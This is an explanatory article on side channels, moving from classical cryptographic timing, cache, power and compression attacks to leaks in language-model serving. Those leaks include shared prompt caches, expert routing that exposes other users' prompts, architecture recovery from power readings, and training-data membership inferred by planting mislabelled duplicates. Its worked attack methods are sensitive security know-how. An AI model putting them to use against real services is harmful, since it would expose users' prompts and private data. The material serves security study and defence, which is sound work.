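# Side Channels from Architecture Choices in Language Models

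## Side channels in computer security and how a language model runs

A side channel is an unintended route by which a secret affects something an observer can measure, such as the time a computation takes, the electricity it draws or the length of an encrypted message. The idea comes from cryptography. A cipher is mathematical, but anyone who uses it runs a particular implementation on a particular machine. In *Side Channel Cryptanalysis of Product Ciphers* (1998), Kelsey, Schneier and colleagues defined a side-channel attack as one that breaks a cipher using information leaked by its implementation.

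Operators of large language models, the programs behind chatbots, serve many people from the same machines and use many implementation shortcuts to save money. Researchers have found that some of these shortcuts expose what users type, what the model answers or what text it learned from. They do not all agree on how broadly the term "side channel" applies in machine learning, but the classical cases are clear enough, and one is small enough to work through by hand.

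### A key bit that costs a multiplication

RSA, a widely used public-key cipher, decrypts a message c by raising it to the power d and keeping the remainder after division by n, written c^d mod n. The exponent d is the secret key. A real d has hundreds or thousands of binary digits, so multiplying by c one factor at a time would take far too long. A method called square-and-multiply needs only one or two operations per digit. The program starts with x = 1 and goes through the digits of d from left to right. At each digit, it replaces x by x² mod n. If the digit is 1, it then replaces x by x·c mod n; otherwise it skips that multiplication.

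With the toy numbers c = 3, n = 55 and d = 11, which is 1011 in binary, the program does this:

| Key bit | Square | Multiply by 3 | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1² = 1 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 2 |
| 0 | 3² = 9 | skipped | 1 |
| 1 | 9² = 81, remainder 26 | 26 × 3 = 78, remainder 23 | 2 |
| 1 | 23² = 529, remainder 34 | 34 × 3 = 102, remainder 47 | 2 |

That makes seven operations. The key 1000 would have taken five, and 1111 would have taken eight. If all operations take equally long, an observer who can time the computation precisely enough learns how many digits are 1. Eight four-digit keys begin with 1, and only three of them (1011, 1101 and 1110) take seven operations, so a single timing cuts the candidates from eight to three.

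An observer who can see the order of the operations can work out the key directly. A squaring followed by a multiplication is a 1, and a squaring alone is a 0, so square, multiply, square, square, multiply, square, multiply can only be 1011. The electricity a chip draws often shows this order. *Introduction to differential power analysis* (Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2011) includes a power trace from a device running the algorithm, in which squarings appear as short bumps and multiplications as tall ones, so a reader can recover the key from the printed trace.

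An attacker who measures the total running time of enough computations can recover the whole key. The attack in Kocher's *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (1996) relies on multiplication taking slightly longer for some numbers than for others. An attacker who knows the inputs and the first few digits of the secret exponent guesses the next digit, simulates the computation up to that point for each input, and subtracts the simulated time from the measured total. The remaining times lie closer together if the guess is correct, because the subtraction removes real variation, and further apart if it is wrong, because the time subtracted for that step is unrelated to the measured total. If the computation has w steps, each with timing variance Var(t), then subtracting b correctly simulated steps leaves a variance of (w − b)·Var(t) plus the variance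 from measurement error, while each step simulated after a mistake adds Var(t).

Kocher tried this on a 120 MHz Pentium with a 256-bit exponent. One exponentiation took about 420 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of only 235 microseconds. With 250 timings, the correct guess for a step of the loop gave the smaller variance in 2,168 of 2,450 trials, or 88%. The attacker can also detect a wrong digit, because no later guess improves the fit, and can then go back and try again.

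### Other leaks, and the part that optimisation plays

Kocher listed performance optimisations that bypass unnecessary operations among the causes of uneven timing. Square-and-multiply is one such optimisation. Kelsey and colleagues described another in IDEA, a cipher that multiplies 16-bit numbers modulo 2^16 + 1. Zero is a special case in this arithmetic, and some implementations skip the multiplication when a zero appears and fill in the right answer directly. This makes encryption slightly faster, which Kelsey and colleagues confirmed on a version of the PGP encryption program. An attacker can sort ciphertexts into groups and look for the group with the lowest average time to find out which values lead to a zero inside the cipher, then solve for parts of the key.

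A processor cache saves work by keeping recently used data in a small, fast memory. Fetching data from the innermost cache takes about 0.3 nanoseconds, compared with 50 to 150 from main memory (Tromer, Osvik and Shamir, 2009, *Efficient Cache Attacks on AES, and Countermeasures*). Programs on one processor share the cache. The operating system stops them from reading each other's data, but it does not fully hide which memory locations another program has just used. Fast software for AES, the standard cipher for bulk data, looks up values in tables. In the first round, the position in the table is a byte of the message combined with a byte of the key, so anyone who knows the message and sees which part of the table the program used learns part of the key. Tromer and colleagues recovered the full key of an encrypted Linux disk partition with 800 writes, 65 milliseconds of measurement and three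 seconds of analysis.

In *FLUSH+RELOAD* (2014), Yarom and Falkner used the cache to attack square-and-multiply. Their attack also depends on operating systems saving memory by having programs share one copy of identical pages, such as the pages that hold a shared program's code. The spy removes a piece of that code from the cache, waits briefly and then times how long it takes to load it again. A load from the nearest cache took about 44 processor cycles and a load from memory nearly always took 270 or more, so a load that takes less than 120 cycles shows that the victim ran the code during the wait. Yarom and Falkner recovered 98.7% of the key bits on average from a single signature or decryption when spy and victim ran under the same operating system, and 96.7% when they ran in separate virtual machines.

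Compression can leak secrets through the size of its output. A compressor replaces a repeated string with a reference to its earlier occurrence, so the output's size depends on the content, and encryption usually leaves that size visible. Kelsey (2002) described how to use this to extract a secret from many compressed messages. In 2012, Thai Duong and Juliano Rizzo turned the idea into a working attack, CRIME, on the requests a browser sends. *BREACH* (Gluck, Harris and Prado, 2013) extended it to the pages a server sends back. The attacker gets the victim's browser to request a page that contains both a secret code and text the attacker chose, and uses that text to guess the code one character at a time. A correct guess lengthens the repeated string by one character, which makes the compressed page smaller. In the paper's worked example, the correct guess gives a size of 99, compared with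 100 for a control request with the same characters in a different order. Against Microsoft's Outlook Web Access, the attack recovered the entire code about 95% of the time, often in under 30 seconds.

Spectre, which researchers disclosed in January 2018, exploits speculative execution. When a modern processor reaches a branch in a program before it can determine which way to go, it predicts the direction and works ahead. If the prediction was wrong, it discards the results but does not restore the cache to its earlier state. An attacker can cause a wrong prediction that makes a victim's program briefly read a secret outside its normal path and then load a memory location that depends on the secret. The attacker can then time later loads to find out which location it was and infer the secret from it.

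In all of these cases somebody made a system faster or smaller by letting it do less for some inputs than for others, and an observer can learn something about the input from the amount saved. This pattern is common, but error messages can leak information without any saving of work. Many protocols pad the last block of a message before encryption, and the receiver checks the padding after decryption. Serge Vaudenay showed in 2002 that a server that reports bad padding, which cryptographers call a padding oracle, lets an attacker decrypt an intercepted message by altering it a byte at a time and watching which versions the server accepts.

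A chip's power consumption can leak data even when the chip skips no operations. Transistors draw current when they switch, and different data switch different transistors. In *Differential Power Analysis* (1999), Kocher, Jaffe and Jun used a guess at the key to predict the value of one internal bit, sorted many power traces by that prediction, and compared the averages of the two groups. If the guess is right, the averages differ wherever the chip handles that bit. If it is wrong, they converge. On the smart card in the 2011 paper, readings at one such moment averaged 116.9 units when the bit was 1 and 121.9 when it was 0, with a standard deviation of about 10 in both groups. That difference is too small to detect from one reading, but averaging over 4,000 traces makes it clear.

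### Constant-time code and its price

Programmers defend against timing and cache attacks with constant-time code. In such code, neither the sequence of instructions nor the memory addresses depend on a secret, and secrets are kept out of instructions that run faster on some numbers than on others. A password check that stops at the first wrong character reveals through its running time how many characters were right. The constant-time version compares every character, collects the differences and returns a result only at the end. The corresponding change to square-and-multiply is to multiply at every digit and discard the result when the digit is 0. Every four-digit key then takes eight operations. About half the digits in a long random key are 1, so the average work rises by a third, from 1.5 operations per digit to 2.

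Kocher pointed out that this change alone is not enough, because the time taken by the squarings and later steps still depends on the numbers in them. Bernstein (2004) argued in *Cache-timing attacks on AES* that table lookups are also a problem, because it is very hard for software to read an array entry in a time that does not depend on which entry it is. An AES program can avoid tables by using only arithmetic and logic. Tromer and colleagues note that this would have stopped their attack but made the program much slower. In general, code that always takes the same time must take as long as its slowest case, which rules out most optimisations.

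An attacker can average away added noise, although this defense looks less demanding. The number of measurements an attack needs grows with the square of the noise. In Kocher's example, an attack needs 1,000 timings when the system's own variation is 10 milliseconds, and about 10 million after the designer adds random delays with a standard deviation of one second. Those delays would average several seconds per operation. Gluck and colleagues similarly concluded that adding random amounts of junk to web pages slows BREACH only slightly. Switching off compression ends the leak, but they warned that it can hurt performance drastically.

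Sometimes a designer can do better by limiting what the attacker knows. Kocher's preferred defence, blinding, multiplies the input by a secret random number before the exponentiation and corrects the result afterwards. The timing still varies, but the attacker no longer knows the numbers that went in, so they can't simulate the computation. Blinding adds two squarings and two multiplications to each exponentiation. It works because the algebraic structure of modular exponentiation lets the program undo the random factor.

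### Side channels and covert channels

A covert channel uses the same kind of route as a side channel, but on purpose. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data and wants to prevent it from passing the data to the program's owner. Blocking files and messages is not enough, because the program can alternate between heavy computing and waiting for the disk, and a second program run by the owner can read the pattern from the machine's speed. Lampson called such paths covert because they are "not intended for information transfer at all".

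The two ends of a covert channel cooperate, while the victim of a side channel sends nothing on purpose. Cooperation lets the two ends agree on a code, and a good code can carry data reliably through any nonzero effect on the machine, however small. In a side channel, the victim's program does its ordinary work and the attacker can use only what leaks. For example, a chatbot whose response time varies with the prompt has a side channel, but it would have a covert channel if its operator had deliberately made the time vary to pass prompts to an accomplice. The same hardware can serve for both. Tromer and colleagues trace the study of leakage through processor caches to Hu's 1992 work on deliberate transmission.

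Lampson's remedy also applies to both. The customer decides what the channel should show, and the operating system enforces that decision, if necessary by slowing the program down or making unneeded disk accesses. Where this takes too many resources, Lampson suggested limiting how much information the channel can carry and accepting that some will still leak.

### How a language model produces a response

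A language model takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word, part of a word or a character that the model handles as one unit. Serving software picks one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. It repeats this until it picks a special token that marks the end. Engineers call this use of a trained model inference.

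Suppose a user asks, "Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?" A program called a tokenizer might cut the question into nine tokens: "Can", "I", "take", "ib", "uprofen", "with", "war", "farin" and the question mark. Common words usually make one token and rarer ones, such as the names of drugs, make several. The number of tokens therefore depends on what the user wrote as well as on how much, and everything that follows takes longer with more tokens. (A commercial service would also put its own instructions before the question, often thousands of tokens of them.)

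The next step is prefill, in which the model processes the whole prompt. It can handle all nine tokens in parallel. In each layer, the model computes three lists of numbers for every token, called the query, key and value vectors. The attention step then scores a token's query q against the key k_j of each token j up to and including itself, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to take a weighted average of the value vectors. The weight on token j is proportional to exp(q·k_j/√s), where s is the length of the vectors. After the last layer, the model has its probabilities for the first token of the response. Prefill adds to the time to first token, which is the delay between sending a request and receiving the first piece of the answer. This delay also includes time spent on the network and in any queue.

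In an ordinary dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, prefill performs the same multiplications in the same order for any nine tokens. A nine-token question about warfarin and one about football differ only in the numbers being multiplied. In this respect, the core of a language model is closer to constant-time code than to square-and-multiply. The similarity is incomplete because multiplying different numbers can still use different amounts of power, and the model begins by looking up each token in a table. Designers also give up this uniformity to reduce computation, for example by sending each token through only part of the network.

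Decoding, the stage that produces the response, goes one token at a time because the model needs each token to compute the next. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change when a new token arrives, so the software stores them in the KV cache and computes only those of the new token. If the answer has 40 tokens, counting the end marker, prefill produces the first and 39 decoding steps produce the rest. Without the cache, those steps would process 10 tokens, then 11, and so on up to 48, for a total of 1,140 including the nine processed in prefill. With the cache, each step processes only one token, so the total is 9 + 39 = 48.

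Storing the keys and values takes memory. A model with 32 layers whose keys and values hold 1,024 numbers each, at two bytes per number, stores 2 × 32 × 1,024 × 2 bytes, or 128 kilobytes, for every token, so a conversation of 10,000 tokens fills 1.3 gigabytes. If the software discards the cache at the end of a request, other users can't learn anything about the text from it. They can if the provider keeps the cache for later requests that begin with the same words.

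The number of decoding steps depends directly on the content. A brief refusal might take 15 steps and a careful explanation of bleeding risks 300, so anyone who can see when a response starts and ends can estimate its length without reading it. The time per step varies less, because each step has to read all the model's parameters from memory. For a model with 8 billion parameters at two bytes each, on hardware that reads two terabytes a second, this takes about 8 milliseconds regardless of the token.

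Reading the parameters takes much longer than the arithmetic for a single token, so one read can serve many requests with almost no extra time. Serving systems therefore group requests from different users into a batch and compute one token for each of them per step. Many systems add new requests and remove finished ones between steps. Batching makes one user's timing depend on other users' requests. For example, a long prompt that arrives partway through can delay everyone's next token. This adds noise for someone trying to time a single victim, but it also gives a customer who shares the machine a faint signal about the other users, much like the system load in Lampson's example.

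Most chatbots stream their answers, sending one or a few tokens at a time as soon as the model generates them, so the user doesn't have to wait several seconds for the complete text. Streaming also turns what would otherwise be one encrypted message into dozens of small ones. Someone watching the network can record the length and arrival time of each message without decrypting it.

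## What counts as a side channel in a machine learning system

Attacks on a cipher usually target its key, but a language model service has more kinds of secret: users' inputs, the model's outputs, its training data, and its weights and architecture. Researchers use the term "side channel" for leaks of all of these, but they define its scope differently. The definition affects where people look for leaks and who can fix them. For example, a programmer can rewrite leaky code without replacing the model, but a leak in the model's design may force its developer to train another one.

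Four cases are useful for comparing the definitions:

- Memorisation: a model has learned an email from its training data by heart, and it completes the sender's phone number for anyone who types the words before it.
- A data-dependent filter: a service blocks any response that copies its training text, and a user infers from a blocked response that the text was there.
- Expert routing: a model sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts, which have limited room. Tokens from different customers compete for that room, so one customer's output can change with what another wrote.
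- Response timing: someone watching encrypted traffic measures how long a response takes and estimates its length.

### Implementation and design

*Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi et al., 2023) summarises the classical definition from computer security, in which a side-channel attack exploits leakage from the implementation of an algorithm or protocol rather than from its design. RSA illustrates the distinction well. Its design specifies the computation c^d mod n, and every correct program gives the same answer. Square-and-multiply is only one way to compute it, so a programmer can replace it with constant-time code and users will notice only the change in speed.

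The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has two glossary entries that differ on what counts as a side channel. The older entry, *Side-Channel Attack*, covers leakage from a "physical cryptosystem" through timing, power, radiation or sound. The 2025 entry, *side channel*, covers leakage of any secret, including what an attacker can infer from the "non-functional characteristics" of a program, such as its running time or memory use, and from indirect effects of the hardware. This wording avoids the question of what counts as design, but it fits padding oracles badly because an error message is part of a program's intended output.

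### Attacks that recover a network's architecture

The classical definition applies easily to attacks that work out a neural network's structure from the machine it runs on. In *CSI Neural Network*, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2018) measured the power consumption and electromagnetic emissions of two small microcontrollers. Layers and neurons appear in these measurements as repeated patterns, which an attacker can count. Timing helps identify the activation function, the formula each neuron applies to its weighted sum, because some of these formulas need exponentials and divisions whose running time depends on the input.

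Batina and colleagues used differential power analysis to recover the weights to a precision of up to 0.01, guessing at a weight instead of a key. The attacker has to know the input to each multiplication. Once they have the first layer's weights, they can calculate its outputs, which are the inputs to the second layer, and continue this way through the network. An attacker who knew the whole network could then recover someone else's input from a single measurement.

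*Cache Telepathy* (Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas, 2018) shows that a spy program running on the same chip as a neural network can infer the network's architecture without physical access. Neural networks rely heavily on multiplying matrices, and fast software libraries split each large matrix into blocks that fit in the processor's cache. The spy program can use the cache to count the blocks. In a network where every neuron connects to the whole previous layer, the number of matrix multiplications is the number of layers, and the dimensions of the weight matrices give the number of neurons in each. If a library used blocks 64 columns wide, for instance, a matrix that took eight blocks would have between 449 and 512 columns. For VGG, an image-recognition network, the attack reduced the number of possible architectures from more than 10^35 to 16. Training and testing one candidate can take days,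 so this reduction makes the search practical.

Much coarser measurements can be enough to recognise a model. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) used a standard Nvidia tool that reports a graphics processor's power draw and temperature to any user. The readings come from sensors on the physical chip, so the researchers argue that a customer who rents one slice of it can also see the effect of another customer's work. They took seven readings a second for two minutes and trained a classifier that sorted eight public language models by family with 95% accuracy. They had trained it on other traces from the same models, so it was choosing from a known list. Nvidia responded that operators should turn this reporting off for more security-sensitive uses.

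Part of the literature reserves the term "side channel" for model extraction, which means stealing a model's architecture or weights. NIST (2025) lists side channels as one technique for model extraction in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) defines side-channel attacks as a class of model extraction. That usage is too narrow for language models, where the secret is often a user's text. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026), for example, describes an attack that uses electromagnetic radiation to recover a model's output and its users' prompts. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) uses a much broader definition that includes timing, memory use and indirect leakage through "input/output patterns", and the last of these could describe almost any attack on a chatbot.

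An architecture can be the secret that a side channel leaks. The leak requires no special weakness in the network, because different architectures require different amounts of computation. An architecture can also create a channel that leaks other secrets. Expert routing, for example, can let one customer's prompt affect another's output. An attacker could combine the two by recognising a public model from its power draw, downloading a copy, and using it to plan an attack on other customers' prompts.

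The classical definition is hard to apply to channels that an architecture creates. Removing the router from a trained model would change its answers, so nobody can replace it with a constant-time version of the same function. The router is therefore part of the design, and a literal reading of the definition excludes the channel it creates. But design and implementation are hard to separate. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that depends on the limited room in each expert, which is design, and on the order in which one software library places tied scores, which is implementation. Web compression raises the same problem. Web protocols provide for it by design, yet CRIME and BREACH, which exploit it, are standard examples of side-channel attacks.

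### More than the model would leak alone

Debenedetti and colleagues define a privacy side channel by comparing a deployed system with a standalone model. The standalone model is a function trained directly on a dataset and queried one input at a time. The deployed system adds components such as a filter that cleans the training data, a tokenizer, and checks on queries and responses. A privacy side channel exists when an attacker who probes these components can learn significantly more about the training data or other people's queries than a similarly capable attacker could from the standalone model.

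Debenedetti and colleagues use memorisation as the baseline against which they measure everything else. A filter that blocks copied text counts as a side channel if its refusals reveal more than the model's own answers would. They compare such leaks to the error messages that let attackers break otherwise secure encryption. To keep the comparison fair, they assume a "similarly capable" attacker on the standalone model, so if the attacker on the full system can plant examples in the training data, the attacker on the standalone model can too. They do not count changes to the training algorithm or the training data as side channels, because these would affect the model even without other components.

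Applying the definition takes some judgement. It sets no threshold for "significantly", and it places the tokenizer outside the model, although a language model cannot process text without one. It also covers only training data and queries, so attacks on a network's architecture need a different definition.

Expert routing is harder to classify. Developers train the router together with the experts, so it is part of the standalone model, which seems to rule it out as a side channel. But the leak also requires a serving system that puts queries from several customers into one batch, whereas the standalone model answers each query independently. The leak can therefore count as a side channel if one regards batching as a component of the system, but not if one classifies it by the router.

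### One user's data in another's output

Yona and colleagues apply the term "side channel" to the architecture itself. Nicholas Carlini is an author of both papers, so they differ in subject more than in opinion. In an ordinary dense model, Yona and colleagues write, it is "essentially impossible for one user's data to impact another user's output", because the calculations for one prompt do not use the other, even if the hardware processes both side by side. The routing method they studied lets each expert take a fixed number of tokens from the whole batch, starting with those that score highest. A token from one customer can then take the last place in an expert, so that a token from another customer has to skip that expert. Yona and colleagues call this influence a side channel and attribute it to a familiar trade-off between performance and security.

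One user's data affecting another's output is a mechanism that can create a side channel. As a general definition, it would be too narrow, because it would leave out an eavesdropper who sends no queries and only watches someone else's encrypted traffic. It would also be too broad. Hayes and colleagues showed in 2024 that an attacker can fill up an expert to make a victim's answers worse. In that attack, the attacker's data affects the victim's output but reveals nothing about the victim's prompt. A leak requires influence in the other direction, from the secret to something the attacker can observe.

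Yona and colleagues clearly have in mind two requests running at the same time, but the wording could also cover memorisation. If a provider trains its next model on customers' conversations, one customer's words may later appear in another's answer.

### Two worlds that differ only in the secret

In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao (2026) study prompt caches that several tenants share. They compare two worlds that differ only in what the victim sends, which is a secret text in the first and an equally long text that nobody else uses in the second. The attacker later sends the secret text as a test and finds it in the cache only in the first world. This comparison lets Sun and Xiao avoid asking which part of the system is responsible.

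The attacker's view includes everything their accounts receive: the content and arrival time of each piece of output, usage figures, bills, status codes and any refusals. Because timing varies between runs, each world gives a probability distribution over possible views. If the two distributions are identical, no attacker can tell from their view which world they are in. Requiring the distributions to be identical applies noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer introduced in 1982 for computer systems in general.

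When the distributions differ, Sun and Xiao measure the difference by the total variation distance. Write P(v) for the probability of view v in one world and Q(v) for its probability in the other. The distance is ½ Σ |P(v) − Q(v)|, summed over all views. It is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they never overlap. As an invented example, suppose the attacker can see only roughly when the first token arrives:

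| First token arrives | Text in cache | Text not in cache | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 100 ms | 70% | 10% | +60 points |
| After 100 to 200 ms | 20% | 30% | −10 points |
| After more than 200 ms | 10% | 60% | −50 points |

The differences add up to 120 points when their signs are ignored, so the distance is half of that, or 0.6.

The total variation distance also equals the best advantage an attacker can have when guessing whether the text is in the cache. The attacker's advantage is the probability of saying "yes" when the text is in the cache, minus the probability of saying "yes" when it is not. Always saying "yes" gives an advantage of 1 − 1 = 0, and flipping a coin also gives 0. In the example, saying "yes" only to the fastest responses gives 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. Saying "yes" to the middle group as well lowers the advantage to 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5.

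The same measure applies to older attacks. On the smart card that Kocher and colleagues measured, the average readings for a 0 and a 1 were about half a standard deviation apart. If the readings follow a normal distribution, a single reading gives an advantage of about 0.2. Averaging 100 independent readings of the same bit would raise this to about 0.99, so a small advantage from one measurement is reassuring only if the attacker cannot repeat it.

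Sun and Xiao's definition also requires the distance to stay small for every possible pattern of traffic, including when the server is otherwise idle, since an attacker can wait for a quiet period. The definition allows a chosen amount of leakage, ε, and full noninterference is the case where ε is 0.

Comparing worlds shows that information gets out, but not that it does so through a side channel. A system that published its users' prompts, for example, would have a distance of 1. Someone also has to decide which effects to exclude. A person who gets an alarming answer about a medicine might send three more questions at once, and other customers could infer something about the answer from the extra load, even without a shared cache. Sun and Xiao call this route a content channel and exclude it by assuming that the attacker does not use the victim's account, that the victim's responses have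 a fixed length, and that the length, settings and timing of the victim's later requests do not depend on the content of earlier responses.

The idea extends well beyond caches. Differential privacy, the main formal standard for protecting training data, uses almost the same comparison. It requires that training on either of two datasets that differ in one example produce nearly the same distribution of models. The secret in this case is whether somebody's record was in the training set, while in the cache it is whether somebody recently sent a particular text.

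### The four cases compared

The table applies each definition to the four cases. The last column uses a general form of Sun and Xiao's comparison, in which we choose the two worlds to fit the secret.

| Case | Leak from implementation, not design | Leaks more than the standalone model | One user's data affects another's output | Views differ between two worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | No, the model's normal output reveals the text | No, this is the baseline | No, if only requests running together count | Yes, if the worlds differ in one training text |
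| Filter that blocks copied text | Yes, if a refusal is like an error message | Yes | No, unless the filter compares users' queries | Yes, if the worlds differ in one training text |
| Expert routing | No for the limited room, yes for the order of ties | Unclear, because it needs both the router and the batch | Yes | Yes |
| Response timing | Yes | Usually no, since a standalone model also takes longer to write more | No, the eavesdropper sends nothing | Yes, if response lengths can differ |

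Only the comparison of two worlds detects a leak in every row, and it also measures the leak's size. To identify side channels, we also need to ask what the route was for. A model's text output is meant to pass on what the model learned, so a memorised phone number is the wrong content on an intended route. In the other three cases, the observer learns from a refusal, the answer to somebody else's question, or a delay, each of which had a different purpose. Expert routing is therefore a side channel even though it is part of the design, while memorisation is a leak but not a side channel.

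Sun and Xiao's definition applies to mixture-of-experts models, and their attack worked on one, but their theorems do not cover such models. The theorems assume that the time a step takes depends only on the number and length of the texts in it. This assumption fails for a mixture of experts, where the content of the texts determines which experts have work to do.

### What the attacker needs

Side channels in machine learning systems also differ from classical ones in how close the attacker must be and how precisely they must measure.

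| Channel | Secret | Signal | Attacker's position | Precision needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA timing (Kocher) | Private key | Time taken by each decryption | Sees messages and times replies | Well under a millisecond |
| Power and radiation (Batina and colleagues) | Architecture, weights and inputs | Electrical activity of the chip | Next to the device | Single multiplications |
| Processor cache (Yan and colleagues) | Architecture | Timing of memory loads | Runs a program on the same chip | Tens of nanoseconds |
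| Reported power and temperature (Chaudhuri and colleagues) | Architecture | Sensor readings | Shares the graphics processor | Seven readings a second |
| Filters (Debenedetti and colleagues) | Training data or other users' queries | What the system returns or refuses | Ordinary customer | None beyond reading the answer |
| Expert routing (Yona and colleagues) | Another user's prompt | Scores the model gives to possible tokens | Shares the victim's batch and has a copy of the model | Small numerical changes |
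| Shared prompt cache (Sun and Xiao) | Whether somebody sent a text | Arrival times of the attacker's own responses | A few ordinary accounts | Tens of milliseconds |

Attacks on filters and shared caches require the least from an attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues stress that their attacks require only the ability to send queries and read the results, without physical access or fine measurement. Sun and Xiao's attack on a shared cache tolerates timestamp errors of up to about 38 milliseconds on the graphics processor they used most, which is more than a hundred times the standard deviation of the decryption times that Kocher worked with. Skipping a long stretch of a language model's work saves far more time than skipping one multiplication, so the difference can still be detected across a network.

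Exploiting expert routing requires much more access and control. Yona and colleagues assume that the attacker has a copy of the model, controls the order of requests in the batch and can have the victim's message processed repeatedly. They call these assumptions unrealistic for now and the attack infeasible against real systems, but they expect later work to relax the requirements.

Prompts differ from cryptographic keys in ways that can help or hinder an attacker. Kocher's attack works only if the victim uses the same key for many operations, but a user may send a prompt only once, which can leave the attacker with a single measurement. However, knowing half of a good key doesn't help an attacker guess the rest, because the key is random, while prompts consist of ordinary language, so an attacker who recovers part of one can often guess more. A prompt may also come from a short list of likely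 candidates, in which case the attacker needs only enough information to choose between them.

### Why rare secrets produce false alarms

Many attacks on machine learning systems test for membership, meaning whether a particular text was in the training set, the cache or the query log. Membership alone can be sensitive. NIST gives the example of a medical study of people with a rare disease, where knowing that someone took part reveals the diagnosis. An attacker can also work towards extracting a whole text by proposing one continuation after another and testing each for membership.

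Researchers usually measure such attacks with a game in which a coin flip decides whether the text is a member. An attacker with advantage a who is equally accurate on members and non-members is right with probability (1 + a)/2, so an advantage of 0.98 means 99% correct answers. But Debenedetti and colleagues point out that most arbitrary samples are not members, so they report how many members an attack finds when its false-positive rate (the share of non-members it wrongly calls members) is 0.1% or 0.01%.

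Suppose an attacker tests 100,000 texts, of which 100 are in a cache. An attack that flags 99% of the cached texts and 1% of the others as cached has an advantage of 0.98. But it wrongly flags 999 of the 99,900 uncached texts, so only 99 of its 1,098 positive results, or 9%, are correct. A second attack flags only half of the cached texts but has a false-positive rate of 0.01%. Its advantage is about 0.5, but it finds 50 cached texts with about 10 false positives, so 83% of its positive results are correct. An attacker who wants to act on the results would prefer the second attack.

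By Bayes' rule, a positive answer is right with probability πt / (πt + (1 − π)f), where π is the share of candidates that are members, t is the share of members the attack finds, and f is its false-positive rate. When members are rare, this probability depends mainly on how f compares with π.

In Sun and Xiao's tests, with the server at up to half of its capacity, their attack correctly identified cached text in 732 of 733 trials and misclassified uncached text as cached in one of 782. One false positive is too few to estimate the rate precisely, but they put it below 0.61% with 95% confidence. If the rate is below that bound, a positive result is correct at least 62% of the time when one candidate in 100 is cached, and at least 14% of the time when one in 1,000 is. The observed rate of one in 782 would give about 44% in the second case. An attack that almost never errs in the laboratory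 can therefore be unreliable for checking a long list of unlikely texts.

Background knowledge can make an attack's positive answers much more reliable. If the attacker knows that the victim is using one of four documents, the starting probability for each is one in four, and about 97% of the positive answers from an attack with a 1% false-positive rate would be correct. Recovering an unknown text token by token is harder. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and one correct continuation, a false-positive rate of 0.1% leaves about 50 wrong candidates at every step, which the attacker has to eliminate by other means.

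Repeating the test normally reduces errors. Two independent tests, each with a false-positive rate of 1%, both give a false alarm only once in 10,000 cases. This works for a fixed target such as a key or a trained model, provided the noise changes between measurements. It doesn't work for a shared prompt cache, because the attacker's first test stores the text there and a second test would find it whatever the victim had done. Providers say they keep cached text for between about five minutes and 24 hours. If the attacker waits for the text to expire before testing again, the victim's copy will usually be gone too, unless the victim has sent the text again.

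## Filters, deduplication and tokenizers around the model

Many components around a model compare one piece of data with others. A program that removes duplicates from a training set, for example, decides whether to keep a record by comparing it with the rest of the set. If an attacker can plant one record and observe what happens to it, they can learn whether a matching record was already in the set, without measuring timing or accessing the hardware. Debenedetti and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023–24 for four components: deduplication, tokenizers, filters on a model's output and filters on users' queries. Researchers have since found that tokenizers leak more than those experiments showed, and that caches that match queries by meaning have a similar weakness.

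### Deduplication

Data collected from the web contains many copies of the same text or image, and a model is much more likely to memorise something that appears repeatedly in its training data. Developers therefore remove duplicates before training. Exact deduplication finds identical records. Approximate deduplication converts each record into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and treats two records as duplicates if their embeddings are similar enough. Developers then delete every copy or keep just one.

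Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a particular cat photo is in a training set, and the developer's deduplication program deletes every copy of any duplicated image. The attacker adds the same photo to the data with the wrong label, "truck". If the original is absent, the planted copy survives and the model learns to label the photo "truck". If the original is present, the program deletes both copies and the model doesn't learn the wrong label. The attacker can tell which happened by checking how the trained model labels the photo.

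Debenedetti and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. They picked 250 target images at random, planted one to eight copies of each, and trained a model on these copies plus a random half of the original training images. To judge whether a planted copy had survived, they trained "shadow" models with and without the copies and checked which group's confidence in the wrong label was closer to the target model's. When the program deleted all duplicates, one planted copy per target was enough to identify 98.0% of the targets that were present, at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. LiRA, a strong membership inference attack that also uses shadow models, identified 2.7%.

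LiRA's attacker plants nothing, so part of that gap could come from the planting. Truth Serum, an earlier attack that also plants mislabelled copies, is a fairer baseline. It found 6.3% of the targets using eight copies of each without deduplication, so deduplication accounts for most of the gap.

| Deduplication | Attack | Planted copies per target | Targets found at 0.01% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
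| None | Truth Serum | 8 | 6.3% |
| Exact or approximate, delete all | Debenedetti and colleagues | 1 | 98.0% |
| Exact, keep one | Debenedetti and colleagues | 1 | 40.9% |
| Approximate, keep one | Debenedetti and colleagues | 8 | 90.4% |

The attack is weaker when the program keeps one of two identical images, because half the time it keeps the planted one. With approximate deduplication, the attacker can get around this by planting images that all resemble the target but not each other. The program in the experiment treated two images as duplicates if the cosine similarity between their embeddings was 0.9 or more. If the target's embedding is (1, 0, 0, …), the attacker can give each planted image a first coordinate of 0.9 and put √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.44 in another coordinate that no other planted image uses. Each planted image then has a similarity of 0.9 to the target, which makes it a duplicate.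 Two planted images have a similarity of only 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the program keeps both if the target is absent. If the target is present, the program groups all the planted images with it and keeps only one image.

The researchers made such images by adjusting the pixels until they got the embeddings they wanted. The attacker needs to know the threshold only roughly. If the guess is off by 2%, most of the planted images are still kept or removed as intended.

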